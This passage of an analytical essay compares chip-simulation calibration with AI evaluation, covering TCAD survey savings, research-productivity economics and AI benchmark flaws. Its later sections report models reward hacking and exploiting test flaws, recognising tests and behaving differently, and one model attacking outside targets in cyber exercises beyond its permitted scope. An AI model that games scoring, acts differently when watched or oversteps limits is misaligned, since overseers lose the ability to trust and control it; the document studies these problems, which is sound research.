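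The 2011 edition also seems to contain a second mistake, most likely from copying the wrong column of the roadmap's 2009 table. The Japanese committee's 2008 report gives the survey averages as 30 percent for time and 27 percent for cost. The 2009 table, reproduced in the slides by Sato and colleagues, has those figures in its 2008 column and 32 and 30 percent in its 2009 column. The 2009 values did not come from any survey. JEITA's *モデリング＆シミュレーション* (2009) explains that the group had also asked users what savings they expected in 2012, and filled in the years between by drawing a straight line.

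| Figure | Time saved | Cost saved | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese survey, 2002 | 26% | Not given; 30% fewer wafer lots | Best cases, by users' estimates |
| ITRS, 2005 edition | Not given | 35%, then 40% from 2006 | Goals |
| International survey, 2008 | 30% | 27% | Success cases, by users' estimates |
| ITRS, 2011 edition | 32% | 30% | Printed as the 2008 averages, but equal to the interpolated values for 2009 |
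| Expectations for 2012 | 39% | 37% | What users hoped for in 2008 |

The difference of two or three percentage points matters less than which projects the users counted. They reported only successes, so the figures exclude any project in which the simulator misled them or they spent weeks on calibration for nothing. JEITA says the figures are best cases, not the average effect of using TCAD. The users also estimated from memory, and no company developed the same process both with and without simulation.

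Respondents could also have interpreted the questionnaire differently. "Development/analysis time" could mean the years it takes to develop a whole process or the weeks it takes to find the cause of one defect. The question about costs did not specify whether to subtract the cost of software, computers and modeling staff. In the roadmap, "modeling and simulation" includes lithography and chip packages as well as the process and device simulation described above.

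The roadmap group argued that the results were statistically valid because replies collected through two different channels gave similar averages. This suggests that the averages were not an accident of who happened to reply through one channel, but it doesn't account for failures that both sets of users left out. The group also pointed out that some respondents knew little about how to use TCAD properly and that past projects may not have exploited its full potential, so the averages may understate its possible benefit.

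In the Japanese survey, JEITA asked engineers to name up to three ways in which simulation had helped them. Next-generation technology received 22 percent of the mentions, optimization and the development of derivative products 19 percent each, and understanding a physical effect 16 percent. When JEITA asked what they wanted from simulation, replacing experiments received only 10 percent of the mentions, compared with 19 percent for finding the causes of defects and low yield. The categories overlap, since faster development usually requires fewer experiments, but many engineers seem to have valued simulation for explaining wafer results as well as for avoiding experiments.

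They complained most often that the simulator gave unnatural results (39 percent of mentions), followed by complicated input formats (18 percent). The committee concluded that modelers had to improve accuracy, including through better calibration.

### What a saving of 30 percent would mean

If the printed figures held for every project, a chipmaker would finish each one in 68 percent of the time otherwise needed. Working on one project after another, it would develop processes 1 / 0.68 = 1.47 times as fast. The 30 percent cost saving would let it pay for 1 / 0.70 = 1.43 times as many projects with the same budget. With the survey's own averages of 30 percent for time and 27 percent for cost, the factors fall to 1.43 and 1.37.

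The savings in time and money partly overlap, because a shorter project usually costs less: the company pays its engineers and runs its test wafers for less time. Multiplying the two factors to conclude that simulation doubles the output of development would therefore count some of the savings twice.

The factors also shrink if some projects save nothing. Suppose half of a company's projects are success cases with the survey's average savings, the other half save neither time nor money, and all would otherwise take equally long and cost the same. The company then saves 15 percent of its time and 13.5 percent of its costs overall, so it works 1.18 times as fast and can afford 1.16 times as many projects. The survey doesn't include the share of projects that were success cases, so the true average savings could be lower or higher than in this example.

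The number of experiments that simulation replaces also depends on where in a project they occur. The 2007 edition of ITRS observed that much of the time and cost of a new technology goes into making the process steps work together rather than into the individual steps. Simulators for single steps were often not linked, so an engineer with accurate simulators for etching and deposition could still need to build a wafer to see how one step affected the next.

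Japanese users estimated that simulation reduced development time by 26 percent in 2002 and 27 percent in 2008, so the savings barely changed between the two surveys. JEITA interpreted this as a sign that simulation had improved just fast enough to keep up with shrinking transistors. It added that a constant percentage probably meant larger savings in money, because each product had become more expensive to develop. The steady percentage also fits with the need for repeated calibration, since each generation brought effects that the previous models had not covered, and experiments therefore remained part of development even as simulators improved.

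Users expected savings to be about 10 percentage points higher by 2012. The 2013 edition of the roadmap would have been a natural place to check this, but ITRS left out the whole table because it "still needs to be updated", and planned a new version for 2014. The 2008 survey predates most of today's chip technologies, so it would be a mistake to apply its percentages to current factories.

### Learned substitutes for the simulator

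Machine learning can speed up simulation. Engineers run a TCAD program on a sample of recipes and train a neural network to predict the program's output from its input. The network gives an approximate answer for a new recipe in a fraction of the time. This is hardly necessary for the 125 recipes in the example, but six settings at five levels give 15,625 combinations. At eight minutes each, simulating them all on one computer would take 87 days, while simulating 500 to produce training data would take less than three. The network could then rank all 15,625, and the engineer could check the most promising with the original simulator.

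The benefit of using a network depends on its training data. Simulator output is the obvious choice because engineers can produce as much of it as their computing capacity allows, but a network trained on it also learns the simulator's errors. If the simulator's results differ from wafer measurements by 5 percent, and the network's differ from the simulator's by 1 percent, the network may be off by as much as 6 percent on real wafers. Testing the network on new simulated recipes would measure only the 1 percent difference. Such a test shows that the network can replace the simulator, but gives no new evidence that either one predicts results on real wafers.

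Training on wafer measurements avoids this problem, but wafers are expensive. A process engineer may have only about a hundred measured recipes for a step, which is not much data for a network with no physics built in. One compromise is to train the network on many simulations and then adjust it with a few measurements. This adjustment is a form of calibration, and engineers would probably have to repeat it when the materials or process conditions change.

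In 2026, imec and NVIDIA tested an AI model for mask correction. It was also trained on the output of conventional software, but the researchers checked the complete method on printed wafers. Those tests covered only lithography, so a network that predicts dopants or electrical curves would need its own wafer tests.

A faster substitute for the simulator can save wafers if the larger search it allows finds a good recipe in fewer rounds of building and measuring. It might not save any, since the slower simulator might have led engineers to the same ten candidates. It could also speed up calibration, where a fitting program runs the simulator repeatedly with different parameters. Engineers would find the best-fitting values sooner, but they would still need the wafer from the 800-degree anneal to find out whether those values were right.

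## Did chipmakers need fewer engineers?

Judging by the available figures, the chip industry uses far more engineering labor than it did before simulation spread. Economists estimate that doubling the density of chips took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, and TSMC and the design-software companies were still adding staff in early 2026. Chips became much harder to make over those decades and the market for them grew, so simulation may still have saved a great deal of labor.

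### Hours per task, per generation and in total

A process engineer may want to know how long it takes to settle one question, such as the best dose for an implant. A chipmaker's managers care more about how many engineer-years they must pay for to bring a new technology generation into production. Anyone worried about jobs will look at total employment. These quantities are connected by

$$E = G \, n \, h$$

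where $E$ is the engineering time the industry uses in a year, $G$ is the number of new processes it develops in that year, $n$ is the number of tasks in each, and $h$ is the time per task. The labor per generation is $n h$. Simulation mainly reduces $h$, and total labor can still rise if the other two factors grow fast enough.

MOS-AK (2014), a forum for specialists in device modeling, published slides showing that the number of masks in a process had risen from 20 to 45 in 12 years. According to the slides, building the transistors takes more than 500 steps before any wiring is added, and logic, working memory and flash memory each need their own process.

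Suppose, hypothetically, that each mask layer once took 50 engineer-years to develop and that simulation cuts this to 25. The 20-mask process took 1,000 engineer-years, and the 45-mask process takes 1,125, an eighth more. Simulation would have had to cut labor per layer by 56 percent to keep the total level.

As with trial wafers, it is hard to say how much $h$ really fell, because engineers would never have done many of the simulated tasks by hand. In the 1960s and 1970s, engineers used formulas to predict how devices would behave. *Driving Four Decades of TCAD Innovation*, a 2025 paper from the simulation software company Silvaco by Guichard, Weinbub and colleagues, recounts that these formulas were reaching their limits as devices grew more complex, and that digital computers could solve problems well beyond them.

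### What "research effort" measures

The longest series on chip research comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017). They asked how much research it took to maintain Moore's law, the observed doubling of the number of transistors on a processor about every two years.

Their figure is often quoted as a number of researchers, but it is calculated from spending. They added up the research and development (R&D) spending of 30 chip companies and 11 chip equipment makers around the world. Many of these companies also do unrelated research, so they used patents to estimate how much of the spending concerned semiconductors. They then divided the total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result, which they call the effective number of researchers, is how many such people the money could have hired.

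By this measure, effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Research productivity is the growth rate of the transistor count divided by effort:

$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{\text{growth rate of transistors per chip}}{\text{effective number of researchers}}$$

Bloom and colleagues assume that the growth rate stayed at 35 percent a year, so productivity falls by the same factor of 18. That is an average decline of 6.8 percent a year, which halves productivity about every ten years.

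The factor of 18 depends on which spending is counted. A narrower measure weights each company's R&D by the share of its patents that concern semiconductor devices, and gives an 8-fold rise. A broader one includes all R&D at specialized chip companies but gives less weight to conglomerates and some newer firms, and gives a 26-fold rise. The narrower measure is probably more accurate for process engineers, because a company like Intel also spends heavily on designing products. But patents are a crude guide to budgets. The semiconductor share of Intel's patents fell from 75 percent around 1970 to 8 percent in 2010, which may only mean that Intel patented more of its other work.

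Intel's own effort rose 347-fold on the narrow measure, mostly because the company started small, with 0.4 percent of the industry's R&D.

### How much of the effort was people?

R&D spending covers wafers, equipment, software and computers as well as salaries. If computing had been replacing engineers, spending could have risen while the number of engineers fell, and the spending series would not show the decline.

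A rough calculation limits how much a falling salary share could matter. If salaries made up 70 percent of R&D spending in 1971, and engineers' pay rose in line with the income that Bloom and colleagues divide spending by, the salary share would have had to fall below 4 percent by 2014 for the number of people to stay constant while effort rose 18-fold. On the narrow measure, which rose 8-fold, the share would have had to fall to about 9 percent. If it fell only to 40 percent, the number of people rose about 10-fold on the main measure and 4.6-fold on the narrow one. The salary shares are guesses, but it is hard to choose plausible ones that imply no growth in staff.

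Using an American income probably makes the count of people too low, because the sample includes companies such as Toshiba and Samsung, and the same money hires more engineers where pay is lower.

Dozens of companies also duplicated some of the work by solving similar problems in parallel. Bloom and colleagues consider a version in which output depends on effort raised to the power 3/4, so doubling the number of researchers yields only 68 percent more ideas. An 18-fold rise in effort then counts as about an 8.7-fold rise, and productivity falls by that smaller factor. This adjustment changes estimated productivity but not the number of researchers the industry paid.

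### Bringing the figures closer to 2026

The series ends in 2014. The journal version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), still puts the increase at more than 18-fold. Company reports are more recent but measure different things.

| Organization | What the figure counts | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | All employees, year-end 2024 and 2025 | 83,825 | 90,557 | +8.0% |
| TSMC | "Professionals", same dates | 40,477 | 44,690 | +10.4% |
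| TSMC | Technicians, same dates | 24,404 | 24,917 | +2.1% |
| Design-software and circuit-IP companies | All employees, first quarters of 2025 and 2026 | 64,403 | 72,544 | +12.6% |

The first three rows come from TSMC's annual report for 2025, which sorts employees by type of job rather than by department. "Professionals" is therefore a proxy for engineers, and many of them will work on production rather than research. TSMC's central R&D organization develops new generations of technology, while its factories improve the processes they already run, so even a count of the central R&D staff would miss some of the people who do process development.

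TSMC's R&D spending rose by about 21 percent in 2025, faster than any of these headcounts. TSMC's *2025 Sustainability Report* puts it at $7.92 billion, 3.6 times the level of a decade earlier. Assuming the income of American graduates grew by 4 percent a year over that decade, the economists' method would convert this into a 2.4-fold rise in research effort. It would be a mistake to add this figure to the end of their series, because TSMC's sales grew enormously in those years and, as Intel's 347-fold rise shows, one successful company can grow much faster than its industry.

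ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 gives R&D spending of €4.7 billion, or 14 percent of sales, and a workforce equivalent to more than 44,000 full-time employees, including those in manufacturing, service and administration. IO+'s *ASML posts record profits but also wave of layoffs* reports that the lithography company announced plans alongside its results to cut about 1,700 jobs, mostly from the management structure around R&D. That is close to 4 percent of its workforce. The cuts are weak evidence that software had replaced engineers, because they were aimed at managers and NL Times quotes ASML as wanting to strengthen its "focus on engineering and innovation".

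The last row of the table comes from a trade group for companies that sell chip-design software and ready-made circuit designs (semiconductor IP). According to SEMI's *ESD Alliance Reports Electronic System Design Industry Posts $5.7 Billion in Revenue* (2026), employment grew 12.6 percent over the year and revenue grew 12.7 percent, so quarterly revenue per employee stayed at about $79,200. Although these companies sell automation, they needed proportionally more people to increase their sales.

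The figure covers participating companies, so it can also change when a company joins the survey or buys another business. Employment does not rise every quarter, and I-Connect007's *ESD Alliance Reports Electronic System Design Industry Posts $5.5 Billion in Revenue* gives a fall of 2.3 percent in the last quarter of 2025. Semiconductor IP brings in about 41 percent of the revenue, and much of the rest comes from tools for designing circuits and circuit boards. The table is therefore better evidence about designing chips than about developing manufacturing processes.

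### Simulation became an engineering job

Headcounts do not show what engineers spend their time on. For that, the evidence comes mostly from people who work in simulation.

Mark Stettler, who worked in process modeling at Intel, says in *Device and process modeling* (2014) that Intel had placed TCAD engineers inside the groups that develop each technology since its founding. Modelers working alongside process engineers can explain a strange wafer result or suggest which experiment to run next, and they hear quickly when a prediction is wrong.

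Stettler also reports that modelers' work changed dramatically in the 20 years before 2014. They increasingly simulated materials at the atomic scale and studied defects, and they had to connect these detailed methods to older, faster ones. Some of the labor that a faster simulator saved could therefore have gone into using a more demanding one. However, Stettler doesn't count the modelers, and he describes the strategy of embedding them as constant. His account supports the view that simulation added a specialty to process development, but it doesn't show whether that specialty grew faster than the rest of the engineering staff.

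Guichard and colleagues at Silvaco write that a simulation engineer's job "has exploded in complexity" since the 1980s. Transistors now have complicated three-dimensional shapes, new materials need their own models, and the smallest devices require quantum calculations. Companies expect the same engineer to be proficient in all of this. Guichard and colleagues say that such people are increasingly hard to recruit and that the existing workforce is "over-strained".

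Silvaco also sells a learned substitute for the simulator, which it calls a digital twin. Once a simulation engineer has set up the model, a factory engineer can try out process settings without a specialist's help. A shortage of specialists is a good argument for buying this product, and the paper contains no data on vacancies or working hours. Still, the complaint is probably not invented, because a software company has little to gain from exaggerating how difficult its field's tools have become unless customers already find them difficult.

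The digital twin is also an example of a tool that can save labor on each task without making the specialist unnecessary. Suppose a specialist used to spend four hours on each question from the factory and now spends 200 hours building a model that the factory engineers can use to get the answers themselves. The model begins to save the specialist's time after 50 questions. If the process changes after 30 questions and makes the model obsolete, the specialist has spent 200 hours instead of 120. The company may still consider the model worthwhile because the engineers got their answers immediately.

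Some modeling work also moved from chipmakers to software vendors. Guichard and colleagues recount that in the 1980s Technology Modeling Associates began selling simulators that had grown out of university research, and other vendors followed. A chipmaker that licenses a simulator needs fewer programmers to write its own, while the vendor needs more. Counting only the chipmaker's staff would make this shift look like labor saved by simulation.

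### Engineers who were never hired

These figures are consistent with simulation having displaced engineers, because displacement doesn't require layoffs. A chipmaker with 1,000 process engineers might need 2,000 for its next generation without simulators, but only 1,500 with them. Simulation would then have displaced 500 engineers even though the company's workforce grew. A shortage of specialists makes this more likely, since a company that can't find engineers has a strong reason to use software instead. Simulation users surveyed by the chip industry's roadmap group also reported shorter and cheaper projects, and some of the savings must have been engineers' time.

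TSMC's revenue per employee is consistent with this argument, but it is weak evidence about the effect of simulation. In 2025 revenue rose by 32 percent and the workforce grew by 8 percent, so revenue per employee rose by 22 percent. Higher prices, a shift toward more expensive products and fuller factories all raise revenue per employee without reducing the time spent on process development.

The argument that engineers' tasks shifted is that simulation creates new work. Someone has to build the models, calibrate them for each generation and decide whether to believe surprising results. Intel embedded people in its development groups to do this, and software vendors hired others. Cheaper simulation also lets engineers attempt processes that would otherwise be too complicated, and those processes need more engineers to handle what the simulator doesn't model.

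Deciding between these accounts requires knowing how many engineers the industry would have employed without simulation. In the invented example, the 45-mask process took 1,125 engineer-years with simulation and would have taken 2,250 without it, so simulation seems to have halved the labor. But perhaps no chipmaker would have attempted a process that needed 2,250 engineer-years, and the industry would have stayed with 20 masks and 1,000 engineer-years. In that case, simulation raised employment by 125 engineer-years.

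A chipmaker could measure the saving per task by taking several dozen comparable process steps, choosing half at random to receive simulation support, and recording everyone's hours until each step met its specification. The total would have to include the modelers' hours and a share of the vendor's. Labor per generation is harder to measure because no company develops the same technology twice. Researchers could compare companies that adopted simulation at different times, but companies with the most difficult processes have the most reason to adopt it early, which would make simulation appear to increase the need for engineers. To measure the effect on total employment, researchers would also need to estimate how many processes and products chipmakers would have given up if development had cost more.

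There doesn't seem to be a published estimate of this kind. Bloom and colleagues do not separate simulation from other research inputs, and the roadmap group's questionnaire covered time and cost rather than staff. Simulation did not stop employment from growing, but we don't know whether the industry would have had more or fewer engineers without it. The saving on individual tasks was probably real.

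### Did faster computers speed up chip progress?

Chipmakers use computers to design and manufacture better chips, which go into faster computers. Even with this loop, the number of transistors on a chip continued to double about every two years while research effort increased 18-fold. If research productivity had remained at its 1971 level, that increase in effort would have raised the growth rate from 35 to 630 percent a year, and the number of transistors would have doubled about every 40 days.

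The factor of 18 understates the contrast, because a dollar of R&D spending bought vastly more computation in 2014 than in 1971. The computing available to chip researchers must therefore have grown far more than their budgets did, yet the extra computing did not produce a sustained acceleration.

However, Bloom and colleagues assumed the constant 35 percent growth rate. They based it on a chart in which transistor counts nearly follow a straight line, and their calculation would not show a few faster or slower years. They acknowledge the debate over whether Moore's law had recently slowed, and point out that a slowdown would make the fall in productivity larger. Transistor count is also only one measure of progress. Cost and performance per watt may improve at different rates.

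Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that exponential growth is a strange standard for calling ideas "harder" to find. Doubling the density of a modern chip adds millions of times as many transistors as doubling the density of an early one did. With one doubling every two years, the transistor count rises about 3 million-fold over the 43 years of the study. Research effort rose 18-fold, so each unit of effort added roughly 165,000 times as many transistors per chip at the end as at the beginning. By this standard, chip researchers became far more productive, even though they became less productive at raising the count by a given percentage. The percentage is still the right measure for the question of acceleration, because an accelerating loop would make each doubling arrive sooner.

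A simple model shows how much the steady pace may have depended on growing effort. Bloom and colleagues suggest that new ideas become harder to find as research progresses. One way to write this is

$$g = \alpha \, S \, A^{-\beta}$$

where $g$ is the growth rate, $S$ is research effort, $A$ is the transistor count relative to 1971, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The exponent $\beta$ says how quickly progress becomes harder. An 18-fold rise in effort alongside a 3 million-fold rise in transistors gives a $\beta$ of about 0.19. If effort had instead stayed at its 1971 level, the model predicts that transistor counts would have risen only about a thousandfold by 2014, which Moore's law achieved in 20 years. By the end, the growth rate would have dropped to about 9 percent a year, or one doubling every eight years. The model is too simple for these to be more than illustrations, but it makes clear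 why steady growth is no sign that chip research got easier.

The measured fall in research productivity already includes any help from simulation, and would have been larger without it. If simulation cut the cost of every project in 2014 by 27 percent, the average that its users reported for their success cases in 2008, and saved nothing in 1971, then without it the industry would have needed about 25 times its 1971 effort instead of 18 times. Under these generous assumptions, simulation saved a lot of money, but the saving was small compared with the growing difficulty of the work. The calculation also assumes that chipmakers could have made the same progress without simulation by spending more, but parts of that progress, such as printing features far smaller than the wavelength of light, may have been impossible without computing.

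Better tools might also not have sped up progress because chipmakers were working to a schedule. Bloom and colleagues note that research programs often treated the doubling of transistor density as a target. A company that aims to double density every two years may use a better simulator to meet that schedule at lower cost, rather than to beat it. Better computing could then have reduced the effort the industry needed without changing the pace.

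On balance, computing seems to have helped chipmakers keep up a steady pace of progress at rising cost. Better computers never added to the supply of engineers' own labor, as research agents might, so the lack of acceleration in chipmaking doesn't rule out acceleration in AI. But chipmaking does show that a technology can contribute to its own improvement for more than 40 years without progress speeding up.

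## Is an AI experiment a simulation or the real thing?

A training run is the real thing. Unlike a TCAD run, which produces only a description of a transistor that nobody has built, it produces a working model that a company could release. But researchers often judge how good the model is using tests that imitate real use, so AI research can still have a reality gap.

### The case for no reality gap

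Chip engineers process wafers because their simulators can be wrong about silicon. AI researchers don't seem to need a comparable step, because the model they want to measure already exists on their own computers. A research agent with enough compute could then repeat the whole cycle without waiting for a factory.

Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, comes close to making this argument. Its *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) suggests that future AI systems may handle the entire development cycle, from forming research questions to testing and refining new systems. Its *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models progress with two inputs, cognitive labor and computing for experiments, and has no input for physical trials. Its *Three types of intelligence explosion* treats better chip technology,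 which involves companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC, as a separate feedback loop. In a newsletter article on data shortages, Forethought says that AI could first become very good at AI research inside a data center, and then invent learning algorithms that need little data from the outside world.

The argument is strongest for training loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text. Researchers usually calculate it on text that they kept out of the training data:

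$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of pieces of text, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that gives every correct piece a probability of 25 percent has a loss of 1.39. At 30 percent, the loss is 1.20. The formula has no physical constants to calibrate. The loss varies slightly with the sample of text, but researchers can reduce this uncertainty by using more text.

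Researchers can measure running speed and memory use just as directly, on the chips that will run the model. Some tasks also have answers that a computer can check, such as a mathematical proof written for a proof-checking program. AI researchers even have one advantage over chipmakers with a finished wafer, because a company can release an exact copy of the model it tested, while two chips made from the same mask always differ slightly.

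An agent could run the cycle by itself for these goals, though a result on a small model may not hold for a large one. But customers want a model that does their work well and causes no harm, not one that merely has a low training loss, and no formula calculates from the model whether it will do so.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

Researchers often measure usefulness with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. They use the score to estimate performance in real use, but it can mislead if the tasks are unusual or the scoring is wrong.

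SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark for repairing software, had problems with its scoring. Each task gives the model a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code from before the bug was fixed. The model writes its own fix without seeing the scoring tests. Some tests check that the bug is gone, others check that the rest of the program still works, and the fix has to pass them all. OpenAI introduced this version in 2024, keeping 500 of 1,699 candidate tasks after three experts had reviewed each one.

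OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported a new audit of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. In 35.5 percent of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One test, for example, required a function called `get_annotation`, a name not given in the fault report, so it rejected correct fixes that used any other name. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description, such as three faults when the description covered only one.

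OpenAI audited tasks on which its model had struggled, so the 59.4 percent figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4 percent of the full 500. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside information, a perfect programmer would score 83.6 percent. The best models had already reached 80.9 percent, which left very little room for better models to score higher. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, so the true number of flawed tasks could be higher.

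Scores were also pushed up because the tasks and their solutions are public, and models had seen some of them in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies, and each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of these, it recalled a parameter from the software's later release history that the tests required but the description did not.

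Flawed tests therefore made models look worse than they were, and memorized solutions made them look better. These errors need not cancel out, and their net effect can differ between models. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI later found breaking flaws in about 30 percent of that benchmark's 731 public tasks too, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*.

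Some flaws in an experiment barely change the result. Anthropic rechecked its model Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, and flagged 11 more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the model still got eight right, and its score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 percent.

### How training rewards the flaw

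A flawed test does more damage when researchers train a model against it. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a test scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more common. A simplified version of one round is

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i \, r_i}{\sum_j p_j \, r_j}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of attempts that use approach $i$, $r_i$ is the reward for that approach, and $p_i'$ is its share after the round.

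In an invented example, a model has to speed up a program, and its reward is the measured speedup. The test checks the program's output on only one input. At first, 79 percent of attempts leave the speed unchanged and 20 percent genuinely double it. The remaining 1 percent skip the calculation and return a stored answer for that input, which makes the program look 100 times faster. After one round of training, this shortcut makes up 46 percent of attempts. After two rounds, it makes up 98 percent, and genuine improvements have dropped from 20 percent to less than 1 percent. The model's average score has risen sharply even though it has become worse at speeding up programs.

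Real training changes a model more gradually, but the incentive is the same. A test that accepts only one function name rewards a model for guessing that name, and it rewards a good fix with a different name no more than a bad one.

Researchers can run into this problem even without training on the test. If an agent tries a thousand variations of a model and keeps the one with the highest score, it will tend to keep one that benefits from the test's flaws. A chip engineer who ranks simulated recipes takes the same risk, and has to build several of them to find out whether the ranking is right. Checking is much faster in the invented example, where running the program on fresh inputs would expose the shortcut within seconds, but someone still has to realize that this check is missing.

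### Models that recognize tests

Even an accurately scored test can mislead if the model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves differently. Researchers call this ability to recognize tests "evaluation awareness." In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means no errors, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. The models also often mistook real conversations for tests.

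Asking a model whether it is being tested introduces the idea of a test, so developers also count how often a model mentions being tested unprompted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so about 13 percent of the time in one set of Anthropic's tests in 2025, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. Anthropic then suppressed the internal activity it associated with this awareness. Bad behavior increased in some cases, but the model still behaved at least as well as its predecessors, so awareness seemed to explain only part of its improvement.

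Some newer models mention tests more often than older ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1 percent of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At its highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6 percent of samples. Apollo had only three days for testing and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment, that is, whether it behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI has since reported even more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, as the blogger thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

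In other models, spontaneous mentions of being tested have become rarer, but that doesn't show that the models recognize fewer tests. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute of Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6. When the institute asked the models after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent. The share of tests in which the models raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent.

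Donnelly and colleagues also tried to detect when a model recognizes a test without saying so. They trained an open model to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognized a test, and not to mention tests in its written reasoning. None of the existing methods they tried could reliably predict the sign from the model's internal activity. But the trained model was rather artificial. With instructions that encouraged the behavior, it used the sign in 99.7 percent of answers to a multiple-choice exam but only 5 percent of answers to a test with harmful requests, so the experiment mostly concerned exam-style questions.

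*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of each of six models contained enough information for simple classifiers to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. But researchers can't tell from a difference between two groups of prompts whether a model recognized a particular test, or whether recognizing it changed its answer.

A model may behave worse in a test than in real use, even if it knows it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six OpenAI models in a safety test with the same models in similar situations from real use. The test measured whether an agent respects a warning or restriction that it meets during its work. All six models did worse in the test. The differences ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió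 que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

The models' performance depended on what they inferred the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3 percent of attempts when they correctly inferred that it concerned warnings, but in only 22.8 percent when they inferred that it concerned resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because they treated the warning as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen checked this by changing the instructions. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose changed its performance substantially. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, and six models from one company are a small sample.

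Safety tests are especially hard to interpret when a model may think its actions have no real effects. The UK institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to be available by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly prohibited using it. Astra often considered that the environment might be a simulation, and sometimes spotted actual mistakes in it. If it attacked only when it correctly believed that the targets were fake, the result would be much weaker evidence of danger. However, the institute points out that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope.

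### Errors about silicon and errors about people

| | Chip simulator | Test of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What it stands for | Structures and electrical behavior on a wafer | Usefulness and behavior in real use |
| Common causes of error | Missing physics, badly fitted parameters | Unusual tasks, faulty scoring, recognition of the test |
| Does the thing under test react to the test? | No | Sometimes |
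| What exposes the error | Measurements on wafers | Records of real use and field trials |

A wafer behaves the same way whether it is a trial or a product, so a chip engineer can trust a careful measurement of it. An AI developer may have to check whether testing a model changed how it behaved. Silicon also keeps the same properties when a new simulator comes out, whereas people find new uses for a better AI model, and the old tests won't cover some of them.

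Both kinds of check become outdated. Chipmakers recalibrate TCAD for each technology generation. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, test environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, because more capable models are better at spotting inconsistencies. Progress in AI can therefore make a test unreliable even if its tasks still match what users need.

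An inaccurate test can still be useful for comparing models, just as a simulator with a constant error can rank recipes correctly. OpenAI found that models that scored better on the warnings test also tended to behave better in real use, although the test underestimated all of them.

### Can users take the place of calibration wafers?

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a method at OpenAI that to some extent resembles calibration. The researchers take real conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model then writes the next reply. An AI grader counts various kinds of misbehavior in these replies to forecast how often each kind will occur after release. Once the model is in use, the same grader counts the same kinds of misbehavior in real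 conversations.

The method was good at predicting large changes. It correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases where the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Predictions based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were right in 7. The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, the method was no better overall than assuming that the new model would have the same rates as the previous one, but it did better where the rates had changed a lot.

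Williams and colleagues' worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. They predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 replies and found 35.2. Calculator hacking is a way of exploiting the scoring used in training. Most of their largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real service. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. By comparing the forecast with real use, they learned which part of the simulation to fix, as chip engineers want to do with a calibration wafer.

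This comparison has a weakness that a wafer measurement mostly avoids. An electron microscope works independently of the simulator, but Williams and colleagues used the same AI grader before and after release. If the grader misses some kind of deception both times, the forecast will look accurate even though the predicted and measured figures are both too low.

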